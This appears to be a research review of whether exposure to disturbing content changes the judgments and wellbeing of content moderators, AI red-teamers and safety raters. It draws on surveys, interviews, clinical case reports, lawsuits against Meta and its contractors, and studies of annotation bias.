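If the moderators most upset by the work are also the first to quit, those who remain will be calmer on average than new recruits, and comparing the two groups may make it seem that exposure numbs people even if nobody has changed. In the first survey, time in the job was unrelated to distress, trauma or wellbeing. Spence and colleagues mention that moderators report desensitization, but suggest that this may describe those who stay.

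The TaskUs figures give a small example of how this happens. The third row of the table follows from the other two.

| Average burnout score | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 17.5 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| The 131 who answered all three | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| The 180 who did not answer the third | 18.0 | 19.4 | – |

Burnout rose slightly between the second and third surveys among the people who answered both. The average in the first row fell because the 180 people missing from the third survey had scored 1.7 points higher on burnout than the rest at the second survey. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

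Savio and colleagues do not know how many of the 180 had left the company. Some had started too late to reach the third survey, and others may have stayed but not answered. The people who dropped out of the data were not a random selection.

A moderation team could also become more lenient because its stricter moderators leave, even if no one's threshold changes, as with the players who leave hostile online games. A company could check for this by comparing the labels that moderators who left and moderators who stayed gave in their first month. If those who stayed were already more lenient then, their leniency a year later would be weak evidence that the content had changed them.

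## Case reports, interviews and lawsuits

Some moderators have told doctors, interviewers, journalists and lawyers that the job changed how they see things. Several describe going numb to the material at work while becoming more suspicious of people everywhere else. These accounts are more detailed than survey scores, but they rarely mention the labels the moderators gave to content.

### A patient in Barcelona

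*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman who came to a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona in 2022. She had no psychiatric history and had moderated content for five years, including images of sexual assault and child abuse.

She had been having daily panic attacks for about a year, along with intrusive images, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She distrusted her surroundings, feared intensely for her son's safety and avoided being around him. The illness interfered with her ability to work. Her doctors diagnosed PTSD and treated her with psychological therapy and sertraline, an antidepressant, but most of her symptoms persisted.

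Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues suggest that a woman's work caused her illness, because her symptoms followed the exposure and resembled what she had seen. The resemblance is the better argument, since she had spent years looking at abused children and became afraid for her own child. But her symptoms seem to have begun only after about four years in the job, and something else in her life may have changed by then.

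Such symptoms could make a moderator stricter or less accurate, but the case report does not cover her decisions.

### Eleven moderators of child abuse material

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interviewed six women and five men from eight countries in 2022 for *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (2023). Each interview lasted about an hour. All eleven participants worked full-time for companies or hotlines and had reviewed child sexual abuse material.

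The moderators described images from work coming back to them, often when they were near children or having sex with their partners. Some had to stop and distract themselves. A couple of them avoided children, especially when a child might get upset. Others had nightmares or were afraid to fall asleep.

Many had learned within a few months to shut down their emotions at work. One said that colleagues "transform into robots." Another got through the material by treating it like a TV series to analyze. A couple had become so numb that they wondered whether something was wrong with them.

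One interviewee felt responsible for a child on the screen instead of detaching in this way, and believed the child should not have to go through the trauma alone. According to Spence and colleagues, moderators who could not keep their distance looked at more of the material than they had to. They may have noticed more details as a result, or become too upset to judge them well.

Moderators also did not become numb to everything. One had adjusted to most material but still could not bear bestiality because they had a pet dog at home. Some found text more disturbing than images. If feelings affect labels, a moderator's threshold could rise for some types of violation and stay the same for others.

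The interviews contain more about suspicion than leniency. A couple of women had started to wonder whether men in general might be watching or committing abuse. One moderator told an aunt with a new baby to be careful even about simple games. Several said they had lived in a bubble before the job and now knew how dark the world could be. Spence and colleagues consider this the most worrying change because moderators may not notice it in themselves and it may last after they leave.

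Some of it may be knowledge rather than distortion. People who review abuse learn how abusers operate, and the aunt may have received good advice. But moderators can't learn from a queue of flagged material how common abusers are among the men they meet.

Hate speech can have a similar effect. Spence and colleagues quote a moderator from an earlier study who automatically scanned white men's tattoos for hate symbols and disliked doing it. The moderator had become suspicious more easily but recognized the reaction as excessive, so they might still have been able to correct for it when labeling posts.

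Moderators' statements that the job has not changed them are weak evidence that it hasn't. Some of the 11 moderators interviewed said the job had not affected them, but all of these gave an example of difficulties when questioned further. They may have been slow to notice gradual changes or reluctant to admit them. However, almost anyone might give such an example if questioned about harm for an hour.

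### The first six months

A startle response is the body's automatic reaction to a sudden threat. It normally fades with repetition, which psychologists call habituation. In *Content Moderator Startle Response*, Bharucha, Steiger and colleagues (2022) studied habituation in 78 moderators who had been in the job for six months or less. Of these, 38 worked for TaskUs in the Philippines and 40 for Sutherland Global Services in Estonia.

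The researchers concluded that habituation depended on how open the company was about the work, and on how well moderators understood it and felt prepared for it, from recruitment through training to live moderation. The timing fits the interviews, in which people learned to detach within a few months. But the study was qualitative, so it can't show how much the reaction faded or how quickly. People who never got used to the material may also have quit before researchers could question them.

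Moderators who no longer flinch have not necessarily become more lenient. Their labels could also change during these months because they are learning the policy.

Some moderators do not become calmer over time. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who moderated Facebook for Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya. Within a few weeks, he was seeing his friends' faces in the shadows.

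### Numb at work and alarmed outside it

The same person can report both numbness and alarm. The moderator who treated abuse material like a TV series also said the world now looked less colorful and life had lost some of its joy.

In El País' *La familia de la moderadora de contenido de Meta que se suicidó* (2026), the sister of a French woman who moderated Facebook and Instagram in Barcelona recalls a summer day at the beach a few months after the woman started the job. A small boy was playing at the water's edge, and the moderator said that a pedophile must be watching him. By then she was reviewing 600 to 650 violent or otherwise harmful items a day.

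This is a sister's memory, told to a newspaper after the woman had died and the family had announced a legal claim. But it is unusually specific about judgment, because the woman seemed sure that someone was watching the boy, rather than just worried that someone might be.

A moderator can be both numb and alarmed, because how strongly an image affects someone is different from how likely they think harm is. They could feel little at the sight of an assault and still believe that attackers are everywhere. When reviewing content, that person might become more lenient about how graphic a video is and stricter about an innocent family photo.

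Moderators who are often alarmed outside work can also label content well, because the best threshold for flagging something depends on how common violations are. A threshold that suits a moderation queue, where violations are more common, produces constant false alarms on a beach, where almost everyone is harmless.

### Doubts about the Holocaust and 9/11

The best-known testimony that moderation changes beliefs comes from *The Trauma Floor*, Casey Newton's February 2019 article for The Verge. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. One former employee had begun to question aspects of the Holocaust. Another, who slept with a gun at his side, no longer believed that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. An auditor at the Phoenix office was telling colleagues that the Earth was flat.

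A former moderator also said that some of her colleagues began to believe the conspiracy posts in their queue about the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and looked up the theories instead of working. Employees whom Newton met on an official visit to the site gave a more reassuring account and said that most of what they saw was mild.

If these people were telling the truth, some moderators came to hold false beliefs while doing the job, but their testimony cannot show that the posts were the cause. Some may already have been inclined toward conspiracy theories, and others may have picked them up from colleagues. A man frightened enough to sleep beside a gun may distrust official accounts for reasons largely unrelated to repetition. The experiment with TaskUs moderators makes it more plausible that repetition contributed, but a single repetition in that experiment made headlines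 seem only slightly truer, a much smaller change than coming to doubt the Holocaust.

It is even less clear that these beliefs changed any decisions. Facebook did not ban Holocaust denial until October 2020, so in early 2019 moderators should have left most such posts up whether or not they doubted the Holocaust themselves. Posts about a flat Earth did not break the rules either.

The Parkland posts are a better reason for concern, because Facebook was removing posts that attacked the survivors as paid actors. A moderator who believed that claim might have seen such a post as fair comment rather than harassment. Newton does not report whether any moderator left these posts up for that reason.

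### The Facebook settlement

Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook content through a contractor for about nine months, sued Facebook in California in 2018. She said in her complaint that she had developed PTSD and that touching a computer mouse, entering a cold building or hearing a loud noise could trigger her symptoms.

In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case, which by then covered 11,250 current and former moderators in four states. That averages about $4,600 per person before legal fees. Each moderator would get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could get more. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, but it promised moderators more support.

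The case was settled, so no court decided whether the content had made the moderators ill. Their lawyers thought that up to half of them might qualify for extra money because of their mental health, but this was a forecast, not a measured rate of illness.

The agreement could also have affected labels because Facebook promised to mute videos and show them in black and white by default. Grayscale made little difference to accuracy on clear violations in the simulated moderation task, but moderators can't hear threats and slurs in a muted video unless they turn the sound back on. A difference between a moderator's labels from before and after the change could therefore be due to the new settings rather than exposure.

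### Diagnoses and claims in Kenya

The largest set of clinical assessments comes from a lawsuit that 185 former moderators have brought against Meta and Sama in Nairobi. In December 2024, their lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. According to The Guardian, Kanyanya assessed the 144 claimants who volunteered and found PTSD, generalized anxiety disorder and major depression in all of them. The PTSD was severe or extremely severe in 81%, in most cases at least a year after they had left the job.

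Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation. It said that it takes support for moderators seriously, that it expects contractors to provide counseling and round-the-clock help on site, and that blurring, muting and black-and-white display limit exposure to graphic material.

These reports are stronger evidence than a complaint because a psychiatrist examined the claimants. But one side in a lawsuit filed them, and they are not a court's findings. It is also unusual for all 144 people in a group to have the same three disorders, and people seeking damages have a reason to emphasize their symptoms. The American interviews by Gauthier and colleagues showed that the results also depend heavily on how the diagnosis is made.

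Sama announced in early 2023 that it would lay off about 260 moderators in Nairobi. If all the claimants came from that group, the roughly 117 people with severe PTSD would make up 45% of it, even if everyone else was healthy. Selection therefore matters less here than the main question, which is whether the diagnoses are right.

More claims followed in 2026. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* on a suit for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, an average of 120 million per claimant. One claimant, code-named MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not conform. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability. These groups may overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

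These are all allegations, but if MAE's account is accurate, fear of dismissal could have led moderators to label posts the way their supervisors wanted, regardless of their own judgment.

Much of the dispute is about who is responsible, because Sama, not Meta, formally employed the moderators. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

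### The Barcelona claims

The former Facebook moderator whose sister spoke to El País died by suicide in October 2026. *La familia de una exmoderadora de Facebook que se suicidó* (Pallas, 2026) reports that her family intends to claim between €200,000 and €500,000 from Meta and Telus, the Canadian company whose Barcelona subsidiary employed her from 2022 to 2025. The family's lawyer, Roberto Castro, said that she began to show symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 2023 because of the extreme violence in the content she reviewed, and went on medical leave. She later agreed to leave the company with a payment of €2,000.

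Castro told Catalan television that she had also attempted suicide before, according to 3CatInfo's *La família d'una exmoderadora de continguts de Meta que es va suïcidar* (2026). Almost everything publicly known about her illness comes from her family and their lawyer. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and no court has ruled on this case. Barna News' *Family to Sue Meta Over Barcelona Moderator's Suicide* (2026), an AI-written digest of other outlets' coverage, reports that Meta did not respond to requests for comment and that Telus gave no statement.

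She was also one of more than 700 former moderators in a labor suit seeking €100,000 for psychological and moral harm. According to Barna News, they allege that they reviewed up to 800 extreme items a day at about 30 seconds each. That would add up to six hours and 40 minutes of uninterrupted viewing, a pace that could cause mistakes even with harmless material. A Barcelona court is separately investigating a criminal complaint by moderators who allege that the companies had no plan to prevent psychological harm.

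In January 2024, a Barcelona labor court ruled that the psychiatric illness of a moderator at the Telus subsidiary was a work accident rather than an ordinary illness. Unlike the Facebook settlement, which covered 11,250 people, the ruling determined the cause of illness, but it did not concern the quality of the moderator's work.

Another lawsuit concerns the 2,062 people Telus laid off in Barcelona after Meta ended its contract in 2025. A minority union, FIST, argues that the layoffs were retaliation against workers who had asserted their rights. Some had complained about the psychological toll of violent content, and more than half had taken legal action over alleged pay discrimination. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that lawyers for Meta and Telus say the reasons were economic, and that Meta's lawyer calls the relationship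 between the companies "purely commercial."

In November the court paused its ruling while it sought the contract with the subcontractor, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026). The contract could also show which company set the moderators' quotas and accuracy targets.

### What the courts have not examined

As publicly reported, none of these cases tested whether moderators became more lenient, stricter or less accurate. An injury claim depends on whether the work made someone ill, and neither side has much reason to discuss how good the moderator's decisions were. A moderator who admitted to bad decisions could look like a poor employee, and a company that pointed out those decisions would be admitting that its platform was badly moderated.

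A different Kenyan lawsuit comes closer, because it concerns harmful posts that people saw. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a petition by two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute over posts from the 2020–2022 war in Tigray. One petitioner's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in 2021 after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel party. The petitioners blame Meta's algorithms for amplifying such posts, but do not argue that moderators had grown numb to them.

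The companies routinely audit moderators' decisions, so they probably have the relevant records. A court-appointed expert could, with the claimants' consent, compare the 144 Kenyan assessments with each person's audit scores over time. The expert would also need to know what was in each person's queue, because the sickest moderators may have had the hardest items.

### Who tells their story

Claimants, patients and interviewees are not a random sample of the workforce. Doctors publish cases about people who are ill, and lawyers represent people who believe an employer harmed them. Spence and colleagues recruited through advertisements and their own networks, then relied on interviewees to tell others about the study. Even a large group of claimants does not give a rate of harm. The 700 claimants in Barcelona equal about a third of the 2,062 people Telus laid off, but the site had been open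 since 2018 and an unknown number of moderators had already left.

Selection can also hide harm. Avoiding reminders of trauma is a symptom of PTSD, so some of the worst affected may refuse to be interviewed.

Case reports, interviews and lawsuits are more likely to miss changes in judgment than illness. A moderator who slowly became more lenient and felt fine would have no reason to see a psychiatrist, sue an employer or call a journalist.

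## Studies of people who red-team and label AI outputs

Researchers know much less about red-teamers and safety raters than about moderators. The research consists mainly of one small survey, two sets of interviews and two papers that extrapolate from other professions. Almost all of it concerns how the work feels or how companies organize it, rather than whether it changes what workers judge harmful.

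### Producing the material and then judging it

A safety rater's exposure is much like a moderator's, but a red-teamer first has to get the model to produce something harmful. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how a red-teamer takes on the role of someone who might misuse the model, such as a harasser or a terrorist, works out what that person would try, and judges whether the result is harmful. Some red-teamers instead play an innocent user, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who wants advice about dieting. A red-teamer may also study hate groups beforehand, so exposure can begin before the model has written anything.

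Red-teaming differs from moderation mainly because red-teamers deliberately help create the vile content they see, whereas moderators come across posts that strangers wrote. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer who suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

Authorship could affect red-teamers' judgments as well as their feelings. Because their job is to find failures, they have a reason to count a doubtful output as a failure. But after an afternoon of producing worse and worse material, they might dismiss a mildly hateful reply as an unsuccessful attempt, which would be a contrast effect. If the model refuses almost everything, they might instead start to count borderline replies as harmful, as the students in the experiments by Levari and colleagues did when clear examples became rare. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on red-teamers.

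### Nine red-teamers in a survey of 67

For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people in the summer of 2023 who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed AI models for a living. Technology companies and their contractors helped distribute the survey. The researchers also interviewed 22 workers for an hour each and later discussed their conclusions with 14 people in two workshops. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red-teaming.

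Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with the content, and their median unbroken stretch was 1.5 hours a day. In the whole sample, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week, and the median unbroken stretch was 3.5 hours a day. The red-teamers' figures are rough because they are based on only nine answers. Four of the nine also moderated content and labeled data, so any symptoms they had may not have come from red-teaming.

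People with more weekly exposure slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), and so did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were uncommon, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point frequency scale. These figures are for the full sample, three-quarters of whom did some moderation. Long shifts can also disturb sleep regardless of the content.

Some workers had become more sensitive in daily life, and one could no longer watch shows or listen to podcasts that involved severe violence or crimes against children. Another worker felt less empathy and compassion. A third felt both hardened and hypersensitive, much like the moderators who were numb at work and alarmed outside it.

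Zhang and colleagues measured participants' experience but not their judgments, since no one rated any content for the study. The most relevant evidence is one interviewee's remark that becoming hardened to harmful material could cloud their judgment, which could mean letting more through or making more mistakes of every kind. The interviewee also described spending nearly whole days on toxic reports, which sounds more like moderation than red-teaming.

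### Guilt after a successful attempt

Zhang and colleagues found from workers' accounts that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. The researchers did not score anyone's skill or guilt, so they could not test whether the two were correlated.

One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then bringing that language back to the team. Another found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts because they hadn't come up with the prompts themselves. This is slight evidence that writing the prompts causes some of the discomfort, since the outputs could be just as unpleasant with prepared prompts.

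The workshops gave less support to this idea. Participants considered 11 challenges that the researchers had identified, and moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. (Moral injury is distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own values.) But only one participant, a volunteer, described themselves as an AI tester, so the workshops provide little evidence on whether red-teamers feel guilty.

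A red-teamer who feels guilty about producing an output might rate it as less severe to feel better, or as more severe because it was so unpleasant to produce.

### The strain of playing a villain

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that role-play puts a particular strain on red-teamers. They call the work "interactional labor" because the red-teamer and the model create the distressing material together. They compare it with the work of four other professions, all of which a red-teamer may do in one session: actors play malicious characters, mental health professionals have to come to terms with their part in possible harm, conflict photographers document terrible things, and moderators review such things repeatedly.

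The argument that taking part is worse than watching relies on research into other activities. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. Red-teamers, however, don't kill anyone, and they know they are interacting with software.

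A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is more relevant. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman when she answered memory questions incorrectly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The stress was weaker when she communicated only by text, but still above participants' baseline. This makes it plausible that mistreating an imaginary person is stressful. The experiment does not show that the stress lasts for weeks. Participants were also reacting to a victim's apparent pain, which many red-teaming sessions do not involve.

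Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report impaired sleep, nightmares and hypervigilance. They cite press accounts and the survey by Zhang and colleagues, and did not measure red-teamers' symptoms or judgments themselves for this argument. The survey's figures for sleep and nightmares cover all content workers, so they are not evidence that red-teamers in particular have these problems.

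They also cite a survey as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of moderators. This seems to misread the survey by Spence and colleagues, in which 93.1% of moderators fell outside the healthy range and only about a third had moderate to severe distress. The error makes the comparison with moderators more alarming than it should be.

### What carries over from moderation

Gillespie and colleagues want researchers to study red-teamers before the problems of content moderation become entrenched in red-teaming. Red-teamers look for many of the same things that moderators remove, including graphic violence, hate speech and child abuse. Social media companies were slow to recognize how the work affected moderators, partly because contractors and confidentiality agreements kept it hidden. AI companies are now setting up similar arrangements.

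This essay says it does not rest on any particular empirical study. It acknowledges that there is little research on how red-teaming affects people and mainly cites a survey by Zhang and colleagues. Pendse and colleagues rely on the same survey and on this essay. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In the early days of social media, moderators often followed the rule of thumb "Feel bad? Take it down." Gillespie and colleagues describe red-teaming as similarly intuitive, with teams devising their own lists of harms as they go. Numbness may therefore affect the judgments of a red-teamer without a detailed standard more than those of a moderator with a long rulebook. But a team that writes its own standard can also change it deliberately, and outsiders could mistake that change for drift.

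The analogy is weaker in other respects. The red-teamers in the 2023 survey had shorter exposure than most of the other workers. Many red-teamers can choose a topic or stop a conversation, whereas a moderator gets whatever is next in the queue. The people in AI-generated scenes are often invented, which might make the scenes easier to bear. It also complicates diagnosis, because a red-teamer who saw only invented scenes might have all the symptoms of PTSD without the kind of exposure the diagnosis requires.

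Moderation research also contains little about guilt over having produced the material. If guilt is the main problem, blurring images will not help much. Splitting the prompt writing among several people or using a prepared list of prompts might help, although red-teamers would probably find fewer new failures with a prepared list.

### What workers learn before they accept a task

Many people who label or provoke harmful outputs are crowdworkers, who do short tasks on online platforms. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks, 16 from industry and seven from universities, to learn whether they told workers about risks to their well-being and how they decided. Nine of the designers had created tasks in which workers wrote adversarial prompts.

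The researchers found no common standard among task designers for judging the risk to workers or warning them about it. One designer assumed that crowdworkers were already used to harmful material from ordinary internet use. Another thought that workers might be much more sensitive and reviewed the content with colleagues to decide how much was too much. Some thought an accurate task description was enough warning. Others added a vague line about sensitive material or listed "toxicity" as a keyword, and a few described both the content and its possible effects, such as fear and depression.

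Workers could sometimes leave partway through, but one designer said that anyone who did would not get paid. Another designer stopped asking for feedback because they thought workers would exaggerate their complaints. A designer who did ask heard from one worker that the content had given him PTSD.

The designers volunteered for an interview about responsible practice, and all but one were in the United States. Designers who never think about warnings were probably less likely to take part, so ordinary practice may be worse.

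Qian and colleagues did not measure workers' judgments either, but when one designer failed to warn workers adequately, more of them gave short, vague answers, perhaps because they were paying less attention. Several designers worried, however, that warnings would put people off or influence how they approached the task.

If a content warning works as intended, sensitive people will turn the task down, and those who remain may be more tolerant than the public. Their labels could then be more lenient even though no rater's standards had changed. A warning might also change how those who stay rate the content. In the German and American experiment by Munzert and colleagues, introductions that raised the issue of offensive content slightly lowered offensiveness ratings. Designers could check for both effects by randomly varying the warning and having everyone label the same items.

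### Safeguards at laboratories and contractors

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported on several hundred untrained crowdworkers they had asked to make a chatbot behave badly. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the company consulted trust and safety professionals about how to protect these workers. Pendse and colleagues add that it measured the workers' well-being and that they felt positive about the task. This is a counterexample to the darker accounts, but it concerns mood during an early project, and people who disliked the work could have stopped.

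Anthropic's crowdworkers both provoked the chatbot and judged its replies for harm. The well-being measures do not show whether those judgments changed as the workers gained experience.

Gillespie and colleagues list further protections that companies have used or recommended: content warnings, breaks, mood checks, the right to opt out, and a choice of topics. Letting workers choose topics could leave the worst material to the least sensitive people, as on the moderation team whose members passed difficult images to one another.

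OpenAI describes mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent as important for its outside red-teamers, according to Pendse and colleagues. All 67 workers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 43 of the other 58 respondents. With so few red-teamers, the difference could easily be due to chance. One interviewee did not feel affected enough to use the support, and another said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors."

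At a hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to provoke harmful outputs from large language models. Nobody used the on-call therapists, and the organizers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help and not ask for it.

Conditions at contractors are harder to establish. Qian and colleagues found that the annotation companies DataAnnotation, Remotasks and Surge AI published little information about how they warn workers, while Prolific, a platform for online studies, asks task designers to declare sensitive content. RMIT University's newsletter *The Repost* reported in July 2026 that psychological support still varies among technology firms.

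Workers' organizations and campaigners have also collected complaints. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, and reports PTSD, substance dependency and exploitative contracts. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists a lack of mental health protections among the problems of data workers in the United States. Both reports cover working conditions and do not assess the accuracy of labels.

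In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) proposed a workshop on shared libraries of scenarios and role prompts, as part of an effort to build better support into red-teamers' work. If these libraries become widely used, more red-teamers will work from material that someone else wrote, which might ease their guilt without reducing how much disturbing content they see.

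### Moderators whose decisions train software

A company can save a post with the moderator's label and train software to predict the label from the post. If the moderator's threshold has shifted, the software will learn from labels that reflect the shift.

Some moderators say they did not know their work was used to train AI. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), published in November, describes people who spent years looking at the worst of social media and says nobody told them what the work was for. Its headline says they were sacrificed to train AI. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026), published a few days later, reports that moderators in Barcelona had been assured they were tracking down fake news. Meta says publicly that its reviewers' decisions help train its software, so the dispute is mainly over what the companies told the workers.

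In April 2026, WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’* reported that more than 700 employees of Covalen, a Meta contractor, could lose their jobs. About 500 of them were annotators who check material from Meta's AI models against the company's rules. One employee said, "We take actions as the perfect decision for the AI to emulate," and believed that they were training the AI to take over their jobs.

The work at Covalen also mixes rating with red-teaming. One employee told WIRED about having to pretend to be suicidal for days on end. In the Irish Examiner article *'AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online'*, a former annotator said that trainers had to "think like a predator." Job titles such as "annotator" therefore don't reliably indicate whether someone reads disturbing material or helps to produce it.

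Knowing what the labels are for might make workers more careful, because one mistake could influence many later decisions. It might also make them less careful if they expect the software to replace them. The press reports don't settle this, because they contain workers' accounts but no comparison of the workers' labels.

*Working for the Machine* (Espinosa, 2026) is a personal account of five years as a moderator for a Meta subcontractor. Espinosa writes that companies speak of protecting communities but that "what we do is label." Espinosa also reports that the best performers got increasingly violent queues as a so-called reward, and that their minds stayed on permanent alert.

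If other companies assign work in this way, simply comparing moderators' accuracy by level of exposure could be misleading. Those with the most severe exposure might be the most accurate because they were the most accurate to begin with, even if exposure was making them worse. A fair test would need each person's accuracy from before they moved to the severe queue. Espinosa has a doctorate in social psychology but wrote about personal experience and former colleagues, and did not measure anyone's accuracy.

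### How to measure red-teamers' judgments

None of these studies had red-teamers rate the same outputs before and after a period of red-teaming. Existing records would be hard to use instead, because a red-teamer who gives higher severity ratings in the second month may have become stricter or may have become better at provoking severe outputs.

Researchers could separate the effects of exposure and authorship with three randomly assigned groups:

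| Group | Writes the prompts | Sees harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers | Yes | Yes |
| Readers, each paired with a red-teamer | No | Yes, in the same conversations |
| Comparison group | Yes, on harmless subjects | No |

Everyone would rate the same outputs before and after the work. These would come from other people's conversations, so no rater would have a stake in calling an attempt successful. If the readers' ratings changed more than the comparison group's, exposure would be the likely cause. If the red-teamers' ratings also changed more than the readers', helping to produce the material probably had an effect too. The set would need acceptable outputs as well as harmful ones so that the researchers could calculate d′, a measure of how well raters tell the two apart.

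## Labeled data: detecting a shifted threshold and its effect on a trained model

Platforms and AI developers hold millions of dated labels, so drift should be visible in their records. But labels also depend on the task's layout, the order of the items and who rates them. A change in any of these can look like an effect of exposure.

### The order of questions and items

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and three people labeled each tweet in each layout. Everyone got the same definitions.

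| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

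The highest share of hate speech labels was a quarter larger than the lowest, although only the layout of the labeling screen differed. A company that redesigned the screen halfway through the year could easily mistake the resulting change for drift in its raters' judgments.

The last two layouts come closest to a test of exposure. People judged up to 50 tweets for either hate speech or offensive language, then judged the same tweets for the other. They labeled tweets offensive 54.4% of the time on the second pass, compared with 59.0% on the first, and hate speech 31.8% of the time, compared with 33.5%. The lower rates could reflect growing leniency, but Kern and colleagues suspect boredom and fatigue, which they did not test. Someone who has already called a tweet hate speech may also see less need to call it offensive.

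Kern and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues that found a larger difference. People labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second. According to *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, a 2024 follow-up by Beck and colleagues found order effects in the labeling of hate speech and offensive language. These effects occurred within a single sitting, so they are weak evidence of what happens over months.

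### Labels and past exposure

No public dataset seems to record how much disturbing material each rater had seen at work before giving each label. The nearest substitute is a survey of ordinary internet users, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), in which 17,280 Americans each rated 20 random comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were multiplied by 0.78 for people who regularly saw others targeted by toxic content and by 1.48 for people who had been targets themselves. If half of raters would otherwise call a comment toxic, 44% of the first group and 60% of the second would do so.

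Kumar and colleagues suggest that desensitization may explain the lower figure. As in the Polish surveys, tolerance may instead have led to the exposure. Participants also reported their own exposure, and did so after rating the comments.

*Who and What?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. Only two of the rater characteristics it tested predicted toxicity labels in all three splits of the data. Both were opinions about the particular comment: whether the rater was fine with seeing it and whether they thought it should be removed. Having been a target of toxic comments predicted labels only in combination with views about technology, and not in every split.

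*Awe versus aww* had most of the data needed to test working moderators. Its participants judged hundreds of posts that members of the laboratory had already voted acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers could have calculated a threshold and d′ for each person, but they compared newer and more experienced moderators only on how they felt.

Even that analysis would have needed a better measure of exposure than years. Some of these moderators worked four hours a week or less and others 40 or more. A full-time moderator works about 2,000 hours in one year, twice as many as someone who works four hours a week for five years.

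### When the raters change

A company's labels can also shift when it replaces some of its raters. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then measured their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. A new team that scored one standard deviation higher on that scale would be expected to rate those posts about half a standard deviation less offensive. The lenient reviewer's threshold in the worked example rose by only 0.3 standard deviations.

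A change of staff can also make a team seem worse at telling toxic posts from harmless ones. Conservative raters in the same research were less likely to find anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. If a team gained conservative members, it might miss more racist posts and wrongly flag more harmless posts.

Rater groups also differ in how closely their ratings match the severity of content, and these differences vary by type of content. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) compared several groups' ratings with severity levels based on expert guidelines. Latinx raters followed those levels least closely for sexual content and East Asian raters least closely for violence, while men and women did not differ significantly. But in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024),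 women found violence in several prompt-image pairs where men and expert raters did not.

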